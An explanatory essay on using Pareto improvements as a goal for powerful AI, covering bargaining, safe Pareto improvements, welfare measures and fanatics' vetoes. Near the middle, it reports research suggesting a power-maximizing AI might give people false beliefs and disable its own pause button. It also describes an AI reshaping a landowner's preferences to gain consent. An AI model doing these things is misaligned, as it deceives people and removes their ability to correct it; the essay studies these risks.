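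In *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, Armstrong suggests that the only bargaining rules safe from liars are variants of random dictatorship, which give up much of the possible gain. Dalrymple's proposal starts from such a lottery but adds a Nash bargain, which again lets people gain by lying. In the two-person version, person 1 could report that C is worth 7 to her instead of 8. The lottery is still worth (7, 6.5), but the bargain changes from C for certain to a 15% chance of A and an 85% chance of C. This raises her true expected utility from 8 to 8.45 and lowers person 2's from 8 to 7.25.

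The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. Their theorem covers a single buyer and a seller with one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them but only the range and likelihood of what it might be worth to the other. The two ranges overlap, so it isn't certain in advance that a sale would benefit both. The theorem also assumes that the two values are independent, that neither person minds risk, that both can refuse to take part, and that nobody else puts money in. Under these conditions, if both people act in their own interest, no procedure can complete the sale in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

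If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes the sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the least valuable ones, so it loses only about 16% of the potential gain.

Outside money could remove the incentive for buyers and sellers to lie about what something is worth to them. If a painting is worth 60 to the seller and 80 to the buyer, a third party could charge the buyer 60, pay the seller 80, and cover the difference of 20. Each person's price then depends only on what the other reports, so neither can gain by lying on their own. A very rich AI could afford such payments, but the 20 equals the whole gain from the sale, and other people may have a claim on that money.

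The theorem's central assumption would no longer hold if an AI knew people's preferences well. The AI could know that the painting was worth 60 to one person and 80 to the other, suggest a price of 70, and ignore any exaggeration. It would still have to choose 70 over other prices that would benefit both, such as 62 or 78. It also couldn't make the landowners agree, even if it knew that each would lose exactly 1. To go ahead without their consent, it would have to treat the Pareto requirement as a rule only about how people fare, and compensate the owners who still refused. Knowing preferences can also help liars, since Armstrong's liar needs to know what the other side wants. A company that could learn everyone else's preferences from its AI while hiding its own would be very well placed to lie.

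### Losing a bargaining chip

People can lose bargaining power even when nobody takes anything from them. In *Pareto improvements are rarer than they seem*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger philh describes Adam, who owns a rare baseball card that means nothing to him. His friend Beth would pay $100 for it. If Adam gives her the card, he enjoys seeing her happy, so the gift looks like a Pareto improvement. But he has given up the chance to sell it to her for $100. He would also lose that chance if he kept his card and somebody else gave Beth a copy, because she would no longer need his.

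An AI that gave people what they wanted would routinely weaken other people's bargaining power. If it could unload ships, for example, dockworkers might keep their jobs and present wages but lose the ability to win a raise by striking.

One reader replied that such losses are usually much smaller than the gains, so a small payment can cover them. If Beth is one of a hundred collectors who want Adam's card, giving her a copy hardly changes its price, so she could pay Adam a few dollars and both would come out ahead. The reply is much weaker when Beth is the only possible buyer, since Adam may then lose nearly as much as she gains. The dockworkers are closer to this second case because their union bargains with one port. Paying them for the lost leverage would also mean estimating what they would have won in strikes that never happened.

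### Bargaining as before, but with less to lose

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how parties bargain that never leaves any of them worse off, whatever strategies they would have used, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. The parties keep their bargaining power and make the same demands, but failing to agree does them less harm.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to an expert commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert or give way, and whether to send the army or only a political leader. Sending the army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both would send it, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The governments could agree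 on a fixed division of the desert, but each may expect its commission to win more than that.

Instead, the governments tell their commissions not to use the army and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each government's instructions apply only if the other government gives the same ones. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should demand or give way exactly as they would have. If both make demands, the leaders have a harmless quarrel instead of a war.

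The argument assumes that commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, so removing such options doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each side's payoffs. It doesn't require predicting what the commissions will do.

The governments must trust that each commission follows its artificial goals, which would be hard to check if a commission consisted of people or of an AI that nobody could inspect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore uses promises that others can check afterwards. The parties play a *token game*, for example by writing their choices on slips of paper and turning them over together. The choices have no effect in themselves, but the parties have promised to carry out a particular real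 action for each result.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. Its example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so player 2 never concedes in ordinary play, even though conceding produces the largest total payoff.

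| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players do after the token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

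Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, and none is lower than the original. The formula keeps the incentives the same, so in both games a player should dare only if the chance that the other dares is below one in six. The players don't simply promise 4 each after a double dare because that would make daring much safer, and both would do it more often. A player who expects to win 5 would refuse a flat agreement on 4 each but has no reason to refuse the token game.

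Sauerberg and Oesterheld also work out when such games exist. With payments, there is always one if no outcome that the players might ordinarily reach has the highest total payoff available, as in the example. If some reachable outcomes have the highest total, such a game exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's best or worst among the reachable outcomes, and the player has at least one other possible payoff. A computer can check these conditions, and find the best token game by many standards, in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, the same kind of search is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every large game.

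If the players can destroy some of their own payoff but can't pay each other, the search is still fast but helps in fewer games. A third variant involves an outsider. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, three of the four outcomes already have the highest total payoff, 6, and payments alone achieve nothing. The players can instead sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose "dare" in the token game. When that happens, both players swerve in reality and pay the holder with the 24 they save by getting a total of 6 instead of −18. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share the price and keep the same incentives as before, and only the buyer takes a gamble.

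In 350,000 randomly generated two-player games, a safe Pareto improvement was possible in 46% of them with token games and payments, 9% with token games alone, and 6% with the original delegation method. But in 33% of all games, the payments version could benefit only one player. The model also lets players pay each other any amount without loss, and real conflicts may not resemble random tables of payoffs.

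### What safe Pareto improvements leave in place

Parties can accept a Pareto improvement without agreeing on what is fair, which helps when fairness is itself in dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives this as a main reason for its interest in safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before either can see what the other has done. They could end up fighting even if they understood each other's preferences perfectly.

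Two sides can avoid the damage of a war by simulating it and accepting the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) mentions a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won. Suppose the territory is worth 10, a war would do 3 worth of damage to each side, and one side would win 70% of the time. Fighting is then worth 4 on average to the stronger side and 0 to the weaker, while the lottery is worth 7 and 3. Both gain 3, but the stronger side still has the better chance of getting the territory because it has the better army. The people who live there aren't players, so the method doesn't protect them.

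Another remedy is a *surrogate goal*. Before negotiating with Ana, Ben could hand the talks to an AI that treats losing something worthless to him, such as a particular pebble, as equal to a loss of 12. Ana would threaten the pebble if she would lose slightly less by destroying it than by carrying out the sabotage. Ben would still give her the extra 0.5 if the talks succeeded, but he would lose only a pebble if they failed. The AI has to give in as readily as Ben would have, or Ana would go back to threatening him.

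Parties may also have reasons not to adopt an improvement of this kind. If war becomes harmless, either side might demand more, as insured drivers sometimes take less care. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring each side to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part. Even that may not be enough, because an AI might demand 60% in both cases when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. And although a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default, a party may prefer a third strategy to both.

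The parties also have to agree on which improvement to use, so they again face the problem of choosing among A, B and C. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make this choice harder, because they let the parties shift gains from one to the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting, and each insists on its own client's favourite time. Each client values their own favourite time at 3, the other's favourite at 1, a third time at 1, and not meeting at 0. The assistants can keep insisting, but agree to use the third time if they clash. Neither client risks a worse deal by accepting this fallback, because 1 is the least that either would get from any efficient outcome. The result assumes that the assistants can read each other's programs and don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate.

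DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but worries that an early mistake could stop them from doing so. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

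## Better off in what sense: preferences, well-being or options

Ben's surrogate goal works because losing a pebble leaves him no worse off. Nobody would dispute this, since he doesn't want the pebble and it does him no good. But people sometimes want what is bad for them and refuse what is good for them. In those cases, whether a change meets a Pareto requirement depends on whether the designers measure preferences or well-being.

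Suppose that Ruth is bleeding heavily after an accident and refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. She understands that she will die without it. An AI that runs the hospital could give her the blood anyway, and its designers could judge the effect on her in three ways:

- By her *preferences*, the transfusion makes her worse off, because she would rather die than receive it.
- By a general account of *well-being*, such as one that counts years of healthy life, it makes her much better off.
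- By her *options*, meaning what she is able to achieve, she gains several decades in which to pursue other goals but loses the chance to keep this rule of her faith.

Dalrymple's 2023 list requires improvement both by people's own standards and by an impersonal account of well-being. The transfusion fails by Ruth's own standards, so the AI must not give it to her. Requiring both protects her from a well-meaning AI, but it also prevents the AI from doing some things that people want. For example, a man who asks for help joining an order of monks that fasts for much of the year may become less healthy. If the impersonal account gives more weight to health than to religious life, the AI must refuse to help him.

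### Blaug and Hennipman on value judgments

Economists have long disagreed about whether the Pareto concepts contain value judgments at all. Hands (2013), in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, examines a heated exchange from the early 1990s between Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, and the Dutch economist Pieter Hennipman. Blaug held that the idea of Pareto efficiency rests on three value judgments:

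1. Each person is the best judge of their own welfare.
2. The welfare of a society consists only of the welfare of its individual members.
3. Nobody may compare the welfare of different people.

The first would settle Ruth's case in her favour. Under the second, a forest or a dying language matters only for what it does for somebody.

Hennipman replied that an economist can treat efficiency as a goal somebody might have, and work out how to reach it, without endorsing it. The resulting advice is conditional. Efficiency is sometimes plainly bad, and he remarked that one might well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one. He accepted that Blaug's first two statements make sense as value judgments if efficiency is already an ethical aim, but he denied that the third is "undeniably" one. Hands has similar doubts about the third. If brain scans could measure satisfaction, scientists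 might be able to test whether comparison is possible. Until then, the statement looks like a judgment about the limits of their tools.

Hands thinks the two men talked past each other, so he doesn't side with either. Hennipman used "normative" to mean "ethical", while Blaug sometimes also applied it to rules of good scientific method. They also disagreed about what welfare economics is. Hennipman thought it could simply label arrangements as efficient or inefficient, whereas Blaug thought its job was to evaluate policies. Hands suggests that much of the conflict disappears once these meanings are clear, because economists can apply the labels without making an ethical judgment but need one to recommend a policy. He adds that even applying the labels involves an assumption about rationality, because economists usually assume that people's preferences are complete and consistent instead of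 discovering what those preferences are.

According to Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, the new welfare economists defined Pareto superiority by individuals' preferences alone, then added a separate value judgment that a Pareto-superior state is better for society. Mongin doubts that economists can always separate the definition from the value judgment so neatly.

Hennipman's defence would cover an AI that only reports which changes are Pareto improvements. It doesn't cover one that carries them out and refuses to do anything else, because its designers have already decided that these are the changes worth making. But the designers need not believe that people always choose well. Hands points out that being free to choose is different from choosing in one's own best interest. Designers who think Ruth is mistaken could still respect her refusal because she has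 a right to decide, but they would no longer be claiming that she is better off.

### Mistaken and adapted preferences

A man who drinks bleach because he thinks it is water doesn't get what he wants. The usual remedy is to count *informed* preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew the relevant facts. This works well in the bleach case but less well for someone who gambles away his wages every Friday, since he may be misjudging the odds or may be paying for the excitement.

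An AI can't settle such cases just by watching people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a result about learning people's preferences and errors together: without a prior assumption about what human errors look like, the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their goals imperfectly and one who tries to defeat their own goals. Somebody has to supply that assumption, and a designer who thought Ruth's religion was a factual error could "inform" her preferences until she accepted the blood.

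Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having, and the economist Amartya Sen has argued that people deprived for a long time often learn to want little. Suppose Leila grew up in a village where girls leave school at eleven, and at thirty she has no wish to study. If an AI gives every new training place to the village's men, they are better off and, judged by her preferences, she is no worse off. Telling her more about the training may not change her preferences, because she may already know what it offers.

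Designers could ask what Leila would want if she had grown up with more choices. But that woman might have a different religion, different friends and a different idea of a good life, and the designers would have to decide which upbringing to imagine. They could also easily dismiss too many adapted preferences. Someone who loses the use of his legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted too, and it would be insulting to treat his happiness as a sign that something is wrong.

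A general account of well-being deals with Leila's case more directly. If education is on the list of things that make a life go well, she is worse off without it, whether or not she wants it. But when a change improves one item on the list and worsens another, the AI needs weights to judge whether she gains overall. A job in a distant city, for example, might give her better health and fewer friends. The AI could instead require that no item get worse, which would be a Pareto requirement within a single life, but almost every change of job or city would then fail. Measuring only happiness avoids the need for weights, but it would count a drug that kept Leila cheerful as an improvement.

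### Preferences that people don't have

A Pareto improvement can be identified only if each person can compare the new outcome with the baseline, and often they can't. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who wants an automated rule to save as many lives as possible and also to save her own family. If a runaway trolley will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers, she may have no settled preference about whom to save, and software that makes her choose would then record one anyway.

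In their simulations, software learned less accurately when undecided people had to answer, with large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting people report that they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed. They also found that questions about one case at a time can completely miss a priority that applies to a whole pattern of decisions, such as wanting harm not to fall mainly on one group. An AI that checked each of its actions separately against what people want could miss it too.

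An AI that knows a person is undecided between two options must still determine whether moving them from one to the other counts as a loss. Suppose Omar, a nurse with 30 days' holiday a year, can't rank his job against an engineering job abroad. If the AI makes a change only when everyone considers it at least as good as the baseline, Omar's indecision blocks any plan that would move him, however much others gain. If the AI instead rejects a plan only when somebody thinks it is worse, it could move him to the engineering job and later back to nursing with 25 days' holiday, provided he can't rank those two jobs either. Omar would then have his old job with five days' less holiday, even though he never thought either move made things worse.

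Comparing every step with Omar's original job would prevent this, since he certainly prefers 30 days to 25. The stepwise baseline would not.

### Preferences that the AI has changed

An AI that is allowed to change what people want can get their consent by doing so. Suppose it needs Ivan's land for a power line, and he would have to move from his cottage to a flat. It talks to him about flats every evening for six months. The cottage is also damp, and he doesn't know that it is slowly making him ill. The table gives the value of each home to Ivan. Values can be compared only within a row.

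| Preferences that count | Cottage | Flat | Does moving make Ivan better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 8 | 5 | No |
| Before the conversations, if he had known about the damp | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| After the conversations | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| After long reflection free from pressure | ? | ? | Depends on how the designers define reflection |

Weaker versions of this influence already exist. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any attempt to persuade them.

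*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) calls the problem a "manipulation externality". An ordinary externality, such as factory smoke, harms people but leaves their preferences in place, so an economist can use those preferences to measure the harm. Manipulation changes the preferences themselves. The paper asks whether markets can still support a chosen outcome, so its formal definition covers changes that make a person want something else within their budget. It doesn't cover an AI that makes people content with whatever they have, which is more dangerous for a Pareto requirement but doesn't disturb the market.

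Designers could count only *prior* preferences, the ones Ivan had before the AI began to influence him. This would exclude any preferences produced by the six months of talk. But it needs a cut-off date, and it would make every later change of mind suspect, including that of a heroin user who stops wanting heroin with the AI's help. Perrier sensibly exempts changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information. But an AI that chooses which true facts Ivan sees can greatly change what he wants, so somebody must decide when learning is really his own.

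A person's *extrapolated* preferences are what they would want after reflecting for a long time with good information and no pressure. Judged by these preferences, the heroin user's change could be an improvement while Ivan's is not. But a person might reach different conclusions depending on what they read first, whom they talked to and how long they continued, so the designers would have to judge which process of reflection to trust. If the AI simulated that process, it would be predicting consent to its own plans, and Ivan would have no way to check the prediction.

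Whichever remedy they choose, the designers need what Perrier calls a "welfare selector", a rule that determines which of an agent's possible sets of preferences counts in a given situation. Perrier proposes it for AI systems whose preferences vary with context, and asks that the rule depend on features the public can verify. This condition would also be useful for Ivan, because it would keep the AI from selecting whichever version of him agrees with it.

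### Measuring what people are able to do

Turner's idea of non-obstruction avoids asking what a person actually wants. For each goal g, let V_g(on) be how well a person could expect to achieve g with the AI switched on, and V_g(off) how well they could expect to achieve it with the AI off. In both cases the person follows their own plan for g. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals G if

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in G.

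The condition resembles the definition of a Pareto improvement, with one person's possible goals in place of different people. In Turner's example, a person can choose donuts or dogs if the AI stays off, but gets pancakes if it is on. That suits someone who wants pancakes but obstructs everyone who would rather have a dog. An AI that gave the person some money and shut itself down would do much better, because money is useful for many goals.

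This measure works well in Ivan's case. If he would have ended up in the flat whatever he originally wanted, the AI has made him less able to keep his cottage, even though he is now pleased with the flat.

The designers still have to choose the set of goals. Turner is willing to leave out torture and the goal that nobody ever switch on an AI, since any AI would obstruct the second. The condition is harder to meet when several people have overlapping goals. If an AI makes Ben rich, he can outbid Ana for a house she might have wanted, so she is less able to get it even though nobody took any money from her.

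Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about why people would want to be able to correct an AI, not as a rule for an AI to follow. Calculating it would mean predicting how well people would pursue every goal they might have, with the AI and without it. Joe Collman, another writer on AI safety, asked what would happen if an AI did follow the rule. Suppose that people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and are about to carry out a plan that is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. The AI knows a plan that achieves 99% for Q and, say, 90% for P. If it told them, they would probably switch, which would reduce what they achieve for Q by 1%, so a strictly non-obstructive AI would have to keep quiet.

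Collman objected more generally that the rule ranks a plan that advances a single goal by 1 above a plan that sets that goal back by 1 and advances every other goal by 10. Turner answered that non-obstruction was never meant as a constraint, but agreed that strict versions have this problem. He suggested allowing a small margin, such as requiring that people keep at least 98% of what they could have achieved without the AI. The AI could then tell them about the better plan.

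*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a rule for an AI to follow. The AI considers many possible goals for each person instead of trying to learn their actual goals. It estimates the chance that the person could reach each one, allowing for limited knowledge and human error. In the paper's main example, the AI squares each chance, so that reliable options count for more, and adds up the results, so a person who can choose among 20 certain outcomes scores 20.

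To act on behalf of several people, the AI has to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that, at any one moment, ranks situations by the sum of −1/X, where X is each person's score. Suppose Ana has 20 options. The AI may take one away from her if it can give two more to somebody else who has 20, or five more to somebody who has 40. So the rule permits losses, but the gains must be larger when they go to people who already have plenty. The rule also protects a person's last choice, because reducing Ana from two options to one lowers the sum by 1/2, and no gain to any one person who already has two or more options can raise it by that much.

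The designers express success at each goal as a probability, so nobody's success at a goal can count for more than 1. But counting options still compares people, at an exchange rate the designers chose. Twenty careers and twenty kinds of breakfast cereal score the same if the AI's list treats each as a separate goal.

In their experiment, a simulated robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. There was only one person, so the robot never had to trade one person's options for another's. But their analysis of other situations suggests that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more, and might disable its own pause button if it thought it was very helpful. It would offer people a means of harming themselves only if it expected them not to use it.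 By that reasoning, it might deny Ruth the power to refuse a transfusion because it expected her to refuse.

### How small a loss is small enough to ignore

Turner's 98% margin loosens a rule that even a trivial loss would otherwise break. A Pareto requirement could also allow small losses, up to a fixed margin for each person. In the earlier example of two people and four options, D gives person 1 a gain of 18 and person 2 a loss of only 0.1. With a margin of 0.1, the AI could choose D. But multiplying person 2's numbers by ten turns the loss into 1, and D fails again. The strict rule doesn't depend on the scale in this way.

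Percentages don't help, because they depend on where zero is set. Person 2 falls from 2 to 1.9, a loss of 5%. Adding 100 to all of person 2's numbers changes none of the preferences they represent, but the fall is then from 102 to 101.9, a loss of about 0.1%.

To set a meaningful margin, designers have to decide what counts as a tiny loss for each person, which is an interpersonal comparison. They could ignore losses under £10, but £10 may be all that somebody has for food until Friday. They could let everyone set their own margin, but people who wanted a veto or a payment would have reason to claim that no loss was small.

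Small losses also add up. If the AI is allowed to reduce someone's income by 1% with each action, and compares the result only with their income just before that action, a hundred actions can reduce their income by 63%. Comparing their income with a fixed baseline instead prevents this.

Drexler's "almost no one" loosens the rule in another way, by allowing a small share of people to lose. If that share were one in a thousand, it would be about eight million people worldwide. Without a limit on how much each of them may lose, the rule would let the AI ruin or even kill them for the benefit of everybody else. Setting that limit again means deciding how much a loss matters to the person who bears it.

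These comparisons are at least easier than the ones needed to add up everybody's interests. People who could never agree on whether blindness is worse than deafness might agree that five extra seconds at a traffic light hardly matter, except to a patient in an ambulance.

### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues tested a modest version of the preference measure in May 2026 by asking Americans which AI answers to political questions they approved of. Their dataset, called PARETO, covers 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to heated, from Reddit posts. Five AI models gave their ordinary answers, and one of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph from each. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own view on four issues and rated one answer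 on each, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 208,152 ratings.

By their definition, the most neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, among answers that are Pareto-efficient in that approval. The table shows average approval for some of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
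| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues, and no other kind was on more than 15%. This is good evidence that people who disagree strongly can still approve of the same answer.

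Yet the balanced answer is not a Pareto improvement on GPT's ordinary one, even if we treat each side as one person. Average approval is 0.08 higher among conservatives but 0.03 lower among liberals, so preferring the balanced answer means either trading one side's approval for the other's or calling 0.03 too small to matter. The balanced answer does improve on Grok's ordinary answer for both sides. The averages also obscure differences between individuals, since about 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low. To calculate the averages, the researchers had to treat a step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equally large for everyone.

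Approving of an answer is also different from being better off. The participants rated a reply to a stranger's question soon after reading it. The ratings don't show whether they understood the issue better a month later or whether anything in their lives improved, and a reader can approve of an answer that contains a mistake. It is easier for opposing sides to approve of the same answer than the same decision, because an answer about abortion can present each side's view, while a law has to either allow or forbid a given abortion.

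Approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion, and 14% lower among liberals on cutting police funding, than approval of an answer that argued only their own side. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all, even though their own side still had its paragraph.

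## People who object to other people's gains

Some of the people who rated those answers disapproved because the other side got a paragraph, even though their own side had one too. They had an *other-regarding preference*, meaning one about how other people live or fare. Many such preferences are kind, like a mother's wish that her son be happy. But if designers measure gains by preferences and count every preference, a man who hates his neighbour becomes worse off whenever she does well. A strict Pareto requirement then lets him block anything that would help her.

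### Gregg and Jeff

Thomas Cederborg, the reader who questioned Dalrymple's lottery, writes about the goals that designers might give a powerful AI. He had already criticised a similar lottery in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI safety, had proposed that an AI pursue humanity's CEV. The version Cederborg criticised uses an imaginary parliament to settle disagreements. A delegate represents each person, and the delegates bargain on the assumption that a lottery among them will decide if they fail to agree.

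Such a lottery gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in a 2023 note and gave a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if all the others would choose the best future, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell.

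Dalrymple's lottery rules out such a hell, because its winner can choose only among Pareto improvements. Cederborg agreed that this was an important difference but replied that it left the winner nothing to choose from. He imagined two men, Gregg and Jeff, who are both deeply committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI relieves a stranger's pain, either Gregg or Jeff considers the world worse, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. Neither man will accept anything in exchange, not even more influence over the far future, so two such people among billions are enough to block every change.

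Cederborg generalized the claim in a January 2025 post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. For a large group of people, anything a powerful AI might do, including nothing, will make things worse for someone, so a rule that allows only Pareto improvements leaves the AI no permitted option.

Economists seldom meet this problem because they rarely count people who object to others' gains. An economist who calls a tax reform a Pareto improvement has not checked whether it benefits someone whom a stranger wants to see suffer. Cederborg argues that an AI bound by the Pareto rule would have to consider every fanatic's wishes and give each fanatic a veto.

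### Paying the fanatic

A commenter on the 2025 post thought that most fanatics would accept other people's gains if they got enough in return. In the commenter's example, ten people have one cake each, and a button can produce twenty more. Nine of them are heretics, who just want cake. The tenth is a fanatic, who values each cake he gets at +1 and each cake a heretic gets at −1. A second button would torture the heretics, which the fanatic would like, but nobody has to press it. If the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets 1, everyone is better off, because the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 by his own values and each heretic gains 1.

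The commenter admitted that this division isn't especially fair. An equal split would give everyone 2 cakes, but the fanatic would count it as a loss of 16. He rejects any division that gives him fewer than 10, so his hatred has raised his share from 2 to at least 10. The heretics still gain, which the parliament's lottery would not guarantee.

Cederborg answered with the example of a man called Bob, whose objection no compensation can remove. Bob believes that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Offering him cake doesn't help, because nothing else the AI does would change his judgment of it. Cederborg compares the AI to a man who has committed a murder and remains a murderer whatever good he does afterwards.

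People with something like Bob's attitude exist. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals. Participants who regarded the land or the right of return as something they must never trade became angrier and more supportive of violence when the researchers added money to the deal. A symbolic concession from the other side, with no material value, reduced their opposition. So some people who refuse money will still settle for something else. But the strict rule requires that everybody would, which the averages in such a study can't show.

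The commenter also hoped that Bob would change his mind if he knew more and reflected longer. He already tolerates heretics going unpunished and ordinary trade that benefits them, the commenter argued, and heresy might mean nothing to someone who knew the truth about the universe. Cederborg replied that some Bobs might change, but the problem remains if even one does not. He thought Bob's view was unusually likely to survive reflection because it doesn't depend on a calculation that new facts could change. He added that a method of reflection that reliably made Bob tolerant would rewrite his morality in a way he finds horrifying.

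At this stage the commenter gave a 20% chance that no Pareto improvement exists, and said even that was enough to justify more research. They gave a 50% chance that some improvements would avoid objections like Bob's. For example, the AI might create many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which decides the fate of the world. Cederborg thought creating them would itself decide the world's fate.

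Later the commenter conceded that the argument holds for Dalrymple's baseline. If the baseline is a world without superintelligence, Bob objects to the AI's existence, and no plan can remove that objection. The commenter therefore suggested a baseline in which the AI exists but never acts. Cederborg then described a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything and so objects only once it acts.

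A Pareto improvement can be impossible even when nobody is hostile. In another of Cederborg's examples, ancient Egyptians pulled down a temple and built a later one from its stones, which has also since fallen. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple from those stones has a duty to do so. Ahmose believes the same about the newer temple. Each would rather see no AI than one that fails in this duty. Almost nobody else would mind either temple, but the AI can't build both with the same stones, so at least one of the two would prefer no AI.

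The examples are logically sound, and their factual premise is modest enough to be believable. Even if only one person in a billion thinks like Bob, there are eight such people. But the argument depends on measuring people's gains by their preferences. If we measure well-being by health, friendship or happiness instead, a heretic's comfort in another country may not make Bob any worse off. However, Dalrymple's list also requires improvement by people's own standards, so Bob would still have a veto.

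### How much ill will is too much

Most people who resent others' success are more like the fanatic with the cakes than like Bob, and would put up with it for enough in return. How much resentment a Pareto requirement can tolerate is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there are n people, and let g_i be person i's gain in resources over the baseline. Suppose everyone values a change at their own gain minus w times the sum of everyone else's:

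v_i = g_i − w × (G − g_i),

where G is the total of all the gains and w is positive. A Pareto improvement needs every v_i to be at least zero and at least one to be above zero, so the sum of all the v_i must be positive. In that sum, each person's gain appears once with full weight, in their own valuation, and n − 1 times with weight −w, in everyone else's. The sum is therefore

v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n = [1 − w(n − 1)] × G.

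When w is below 1/(n − 1), the bracket is positive, so an improvement must increase total resources. When w is above it, the bracket is negative, so an improvement must reduce them. When w equals 1/(n − 1), the sum is always zero, so no improvement exists. Adding up the valuations only checks whether all n conditions can hold at once, and makes no moral comparison between people.

With ten people the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11. The table gives each person's valuation of three changes.

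| Change | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 | w = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 1 | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| One person gains 11, the other nine gain 1 | +10.55 for the one, +0.05 for the others | +10.10 for the one, −0.90 for the others | +9.20 for the one, −2.80 for the others |
| Everyone loses 1 | −0.55 | −0.10 | +0.80 |

In the last column, an AI that burned one unit of everybody's property would make a Pareto improvement, because each person would be more pleased by the other nine people's losses than upset by their own.

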